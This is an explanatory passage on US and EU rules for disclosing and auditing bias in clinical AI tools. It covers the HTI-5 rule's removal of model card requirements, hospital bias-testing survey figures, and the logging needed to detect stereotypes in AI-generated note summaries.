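A hospital can assess a tool more easily if it knows how the developer built and tested it. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule known as HTI-1 has required certain developers of federally certified health-record software to disclose this information. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that developers had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including who paid for it, what data it learned from, how well it performed and what its known risks were. People often call these disclosures "model cards". Developers also had to manage the known risks.

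The government is about to end both requirements. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program within HHS, proposed removing them in December 2025 and released the final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. According to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, HTI-5 takes effect on December 28, 2026, apart from a few amendments that start on January 1. The disclosure requirement therefore still applies in early December.

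Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer have to regularly review their risk management practices. The $1.55 billion in the title is HHS's estimate of the savings from the whole rule, which also removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven.

Even before HTI-5, it was unclear whether the disclosure requirement covered note summarizers. The requirement applied to models that learn from data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis score clearly qualifies. A summary might count as an analysis, but a developer could argue that it only condenses what clinicians wrote.

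### The European approach

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. Developers of systems it classifies as high-risk must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, build in automatic logging, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organizations that use these systems must monitor them and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The high-risk category includes emergency triage, hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. A note summarizer's status would depend largely on whether its intended use made it a medical device.

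The Act's requirements were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as triage and hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

### Arguments for and against the duties

ONC gave three main reasons for ending the disclosures, according to Nonalgorithmic: clinicians rarely opened the model cards, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit when it first proposed the change.

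Most commenters on the disclosure proposal opposed it. The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents trial lawyers, called the requirements key to protecting patients from AI errors. Other commenters pointed out that the main readers of a model card are the hospital staff who buy and monitor software, not the doctor at the bedside. This is a good answer to ONC's first reason, because low use by clinicians is an argument against showing model cards during care but is weak evidence about whether a purchasing committee needs them.

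ONC's appeal to other rules is also weak. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule. That rule still requires hospitals to find out which tools use race, sex or age, but they are losing the model cards, which were a convenient source of this information.

Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, reports that Epic, a major supplier of health-record software, has promised to keep providing the information voluntarily. A hospital can also require disclosure in its contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

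Model cards would have done little to reveal many of the stereotypes that researchers have found in language models. A developer could truthfully report equal accuracy for Black and White patients without testing how the model responds to a note that calls someone "noncompliant". Model cards were more useful for finding older problems, such as a formula that includes a race coefficient.

The nondiscrimination rule has a similar weakness. Because it focuses on inputs, it could lead a hospital to delete the race field and consider the problem solved, even though Ahsan and Wallace found that models can pick up race from notes that never mention it. A hospital might also avoid thorough testing because the results could become evidence against it. Fixed testing standards would reduce both problems, but they would cost more and could quickly become outdated.

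The best argument for placing some duty on hospitals is that they control choices that affect bias. They select the model, write its instructions and decide who sees the output. The choice of model mattered a great deal in Rickman's study of care records.

### How many hospitals test for bias

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzed a 2023 national survey of about 2,400 hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had used their own patients' data to test models for accuracy, but only 44% had used it to test for bias. About 29% of all the hospitals therefore used models and tested them locally for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those that developed their own models were more likely to test.

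A later federal analysis of the 2024 survey found higher rates. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, roughly four in five evaluated it for accuracy and three in four for bias. Testing may have become more common as the Section 1557 deadline approached, but differences in how the two analyses counted evaluations could explain part of the increase.

Both sets of figures probably overstate how many hospitals could detect a stereotype in generated text. The surveys mainly concern predictive tools, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of returning to the hospital. A hospital can check these tools by comparing their predictions with what happened to patients in each group, but a generated summary has no single correct answer to check against. The figures also rely on hospitals' own reports, and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful study to a brief review of the developer's results.

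### Who could notice a stereotype in use

Whether anyone notices a stereotype depends partly on who reads the model's output. The doctor who wrote the original note may recognize that a summary has turned a relative's complaint into a fact about the patient, but a specialist who sees only the summary has nothing to compare it with. If the model sends advice directly to patients or ranks them on a waiting list, clinicians may not read each output.

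The hospital has to keep the outputs and analyze them together to find patterns across many of them. A standard test would need about 2,500 summaries from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 6.6% and 4.8% in the example above.

If 13% of patients are Black, a hospital that produces 200 summaries a day would have enough in about three months. A hospital that produces 20 a day would need more than two and a half years, but the EU requires organizations to keep logs for only six months. Small hospitals would need to pool their results, which is difficult because the logs contain private health information and each hospital may use the model differently.

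A useful log would record the original note, the model's output, the model version and instructions, any changes the clinician made, and the patient's relevant characteristics. Removing race and sex from the log would protect privacy but make it impossible to compare those groups. Under the Section 1557 regulation, HHS can order a hospital to help former patients who experienced discrimination, and without these records the hospital may be unable to find them.

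Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, in which companies decide whether to approve treatments in advance, shows the value of recording both the model's output and the final decision. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, which means they approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The AI did not necessarily make errors in these cases, since the system may have been designed to send uncertain ones to a person. But if the records also included patients' race and sex, an auditor could check whether the AI held back valid requests from some groups more often. The public learned these figures only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

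The pain audit by Young and Matthews showed that a test before purchase is useful only if it covers the configuration the hospital runs. A developer's test may use short, tidy cases, while the hospital's version must process long records full of copied text. The hospital should test with its own notes and instructions, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model. Its contract should require notice of updates, because a supplier can replace a model without visibly changing the software.
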